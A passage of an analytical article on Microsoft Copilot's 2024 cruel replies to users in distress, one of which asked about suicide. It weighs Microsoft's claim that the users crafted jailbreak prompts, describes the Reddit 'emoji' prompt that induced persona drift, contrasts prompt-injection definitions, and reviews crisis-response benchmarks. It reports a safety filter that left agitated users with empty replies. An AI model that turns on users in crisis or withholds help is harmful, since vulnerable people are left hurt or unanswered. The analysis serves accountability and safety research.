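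Microsoft could answer that filters are only one of its safeguards. Another is training the model to stay in its assistant persona, which a prompt can undermine without asking for anything forbidden. The emoji prompt, which looks like a request for politeness, gives Copilot a rule that it will probably break, with a death as the consequence. The model then has to continue a text in which it has apparently just hurt someone. People who copied the prompt from Reddit had seen what it could do. On this reading, somebody crafted the prompt and it defeated a safeguard.

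The same argument may apply to Fraser's opening message. Copilot misbehaved from its first reply, before the two dozen questions and the Joker, so they cannot explain that first failure. This seems to count against Microsoft, since the opening message only made a request about emojis and panic attacks. But if Fraser took the request from the prompt going around Reddit, as its wording suggests, he had reason to expect trouble. The opening message would then have been the one most likely to make Copilot misbehave, even though it was his mildest.

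Even so, "bypass" is a strange word for what happened, because it implies that the users did something to get around the safety systems. Fraser and the Reddit user only asked for a small favour. Copilot agreed to it and failed, and the cruel replies followed. Of the routes to persona drift that Lu and colleagues described, the Reddit prompt is closest to a deliberate jailbreak, because the people using it wanted the result. Fraser's conversation could be either a deliberate jailbreak or a conversation that went wrong because of its subject, and the published evidence does not settle which.

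Gizmodo's writer thought that Microsoft should not let Copilot produce such replies, whether or not Fraser was baiting it. This is a judgment about responsibility, and Microsoft could still be right that the prompts were intentionally crafted. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can expect some users to tease it, and it is reasonable to ask that the chatbot not respond by telling them that they may have nothing to live for.

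### Was it prompt injection?

Davalos and Bass called the users' technique "prompt injections". On 5 March, a week after their report, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term when they were "actually talking about 'jailbreaking'". He had coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a box meant for, say, a name. The website pastes the entry into its own command, and the database runs both.

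*Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison, who defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters "built into the LLMs themselves". He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it combines untrusted input with the developer's trusted prompt.

Copilot does join trusted and untrusted text, since the model reads Microsoft's system prompt together with whatever the user types. But that happens with every message, including "hello", so the joining alone cannot make a message an attack. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model wrongly treats as instructions that override the developer's, such as a hidden line on a web page telling Copilot to ignore its task and send the reader to a fraudulent site. The emoji prompt contained no such instruction. Copilot treated the request as coming from the user, agreed to it, and then did something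 that neither the user's text nor, presumably, Microsoft's had told it to do.

"Jailbreak" fits better, but only if the users were trying to subvert the model's safety training, and it is uncertain whether Fraser was.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also used the broader term, as Davalos and Bass did. Its January 2024 report on attacks against machine learning treated jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. NIST's later glossary entry, *prompt injection*, drawn from a 2025 report, is much closer to his definition. It describes an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input with a prompt from "a higher-trust party such as the application designer".

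The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, still uses the term "prompt injection" broadly. SC Media reports that OWASP treats jailbreaking as essentially a subset of it. OWASP published the latest edition of its list of risks for language model applications on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection covers any input that changes a model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, whether from a malicious actor or a "legitimate user".

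Both February conversations would count as prompt injection under that definition. So would a message from someone who really had panic attacks at the sight of emojis and politely asked Copilot not to use them. The term is too broad to support an accusation, because it covers people who meant no harm. Readers of the Bloomberg report would have had no way of knowing how broad it was, because the report used the term to mean deliberately fooling a chatbot.

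OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to build the rest of the system to limit what the model's output can reach. By that standard, a successful attack on Copilot's model would not excuse Microsoft for letting the surrounding software deliver the result to the user.

### How the OECD's register explains the replies

The OECD's register of AI incidents has at least three entries on Copilot's replies, and they give different causes. *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses*, which mainly concerns SupremacyAGI but mentions users with PTSD, attributes the replies to a crafted prompt with which someone "maliciously manipulated" Copilot.

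The summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* likewise attributes the replies to prompt injection that bypassed the safety filters. But the assessment below it mentions at least one user who reported harmful replies "without such manipulation". This user is probably Fraser, in which case the assessment treats his denial as a finding. The OECD entry that mentions the Joker refers to several users rather than one, and contrasts Microsoft's explanation with their getting harmful replies "even with standard interactions".

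Software generated all three entries, apparently from press coverage, and the OECD attaches a notice that they do not represent its official views. They add no evidence about what happened, but they show that the same few news stories can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the summary is based on Microsoft's statement or Fraser's. Counting entries in the register to measure how often AI systems cause harm could also mislead, because these three overlap.

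The phrase "standard interactions" overstates how ordinary either user's prompts were. Few people send a chatbot two dozen questions at once or warn it that a third emoji will kill them.

### Could a sincere user have typed something similar?

Someone in danger could easily have typed Fraser's question, since people thinking about suicide do ask whether they should end it all, and they may well ask a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her case is not evidence of how Copilot treated anyone, but it shows that such messages are not always tests.

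The rest of Fraser's conversation is less typical, though it is easy to imagine a sincere user writing parts of it. Some people dislike emojis, and some use screen readers, which read out the name of each one. An anxious person might send a long, rambling list of questions, or misremember what the chatbot had said earlier. It would be unusual for one person to do all of this, but they could do it without meaning to deceive.

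The Reddit prompt is different because a sincere user might ask Copilot to avoid emojis for a medical reason, but would not set a lethal limit of three and then include four. The evidence is mixed on whether a toned-down version would have had the same effect. Roach's more believable version, which mentioned only distress, got a milder reply, which favours Microsoft. But Fraser's mention of panic attacks was about as believable, and Copilot called his phobia hilarious.

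Nobody seems to have published a test that put Fraser's question to the Copilot of February 2024 many times in new conversations, with no emojis, lists or Joker beforehand. If the replies had all been kind, Microsoft's account would be much more plausible, but even one cruel reply would have been a serious problem. Fraser told Ben that when he posts a chatbot's mistake, people often respond with screenshots in which it gets the same question right. He argues that this makes things worse, because a user cannot know in advance which reply they will get. That unpredictability is a nuisance when the question is a riddle, but it is more serious when someone asks about suicide, because they may read only one reply.

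### Who is an intended user?

If using Copilot "as intended" means not trying to provoke it, Microsoft made a factual claim that it could have supported with data. But if it means any use that doesn't lead to replies like these, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason for reassurance.

It could also refer to the purpose of the product. Microsoft might say that it built Copilot to answer questions and help with writing, not for people in a crisis. That would be hard to reconcile with how it distributed the product. Fraser complained on X that Microsoft had offered it to everyone. Davalos and Bass pointed out that the company was then pushing Copilot to consumers and businesses by building it into Windows, Office and security software. A product with that reach will have users who are depressed or suicidal, even if Microsoft didn't design it for them.

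Microsoft's later plans make the narrow reading even less plausible. In May 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who took over Microsoft's consumer AI business after the Copilot incident, gave an interview to *Bloomberg Businessweek*. *Microsoft wants its AI Copilot app to lure Gen Z from rivals* (Nolan, 2025) paraphrases him as believing that people who see Copilot as a friend or therapist will find it harder to switch to a competitor. His team had been teaching the chatbot empathy, humor and kindness. When Suleyman told it in a demonstration that he was struggling with anxiety, it replied, "Tough situations can fog up clear thinking."

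These remarks cannot establish what Microsoft intended 15 months earlier, under different management. But a company that hopes users will confide in its chatbot cannot also treat a confession of distress as misuse. Fraser's first message, about panic attacks, was fairly similar to Suleyman's sales demonstration. Both looked like reasonable tests of how Copilot responds to someone with anxiety.

Roach also objected to Copilot's failure to offer help, arguing that a helpful assistant shouldn't make PTSD resources so hard to find.

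A chatbot cannot solve this by working out who is sincere. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, notes that even assessments designed to predict suicide and self-harm do so poorly. It also lists detection across contexts and cultures among the problems companies face when adding safeguards. If Copilot cannot reliably tell a tester from a person at risk, the safer policy is to answer both as though they might be at risk, since an unnecessary crisis number does a tester little harm.

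### How chatbots treat users in crisis now

Fraser's question about suicide was about as direct as such a question can be, and Copilot failed to answer it safely. By 2026, the leading chatbots mostly passed this kind of test. In May, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported on an evaluation of six major models by Mpathic, a Seattle company. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but they did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

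In October, TIME published Nix's (2026) *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, which reported on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. That research is probably DistressBench, which was published the same month and has the same main finding. Rein and colleagues gave each conversation a weighted checklist of what a good reply should do, and three AI judges decided which items a model's reply met. The best of the 25 models earned 88.4% of the available weight and the median model 71.4%, compared with 98.7% for replies that clinicians had prepared with the checklist in front of them.

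Models did best at restraint, with the median model meeting 98.2% of the criteria for not moralising and 94.5% of those for avoiding harm. They were worse at acting on what they had noticed. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. But in 94.5% of the 200 such conversations that the researchers examined, the model still pointed the user towards some kind of human help.

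The 25 models did not include Copilot or any model from Microsoft. They did include three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but those results would not carry over to Copilot even if it used one of these versions. The researchers gave the models a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, whereas Copilot adds Microsoft's own system prompt and filters. So the study cannot show whether Copilot now treats people in crisis well, and it is even weaker evidence about the GPT-4 Turbo version that Fraser used.

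One of its results bears on Microsoft's decision to respond with stronger filters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, which the researchers attributed to a filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. The filter seemed to react more to hostile language than to danger. Many safety tests would count each empty reply as a success because the model said nothing harmful, but an upset person who had asked for help would have received no answer.
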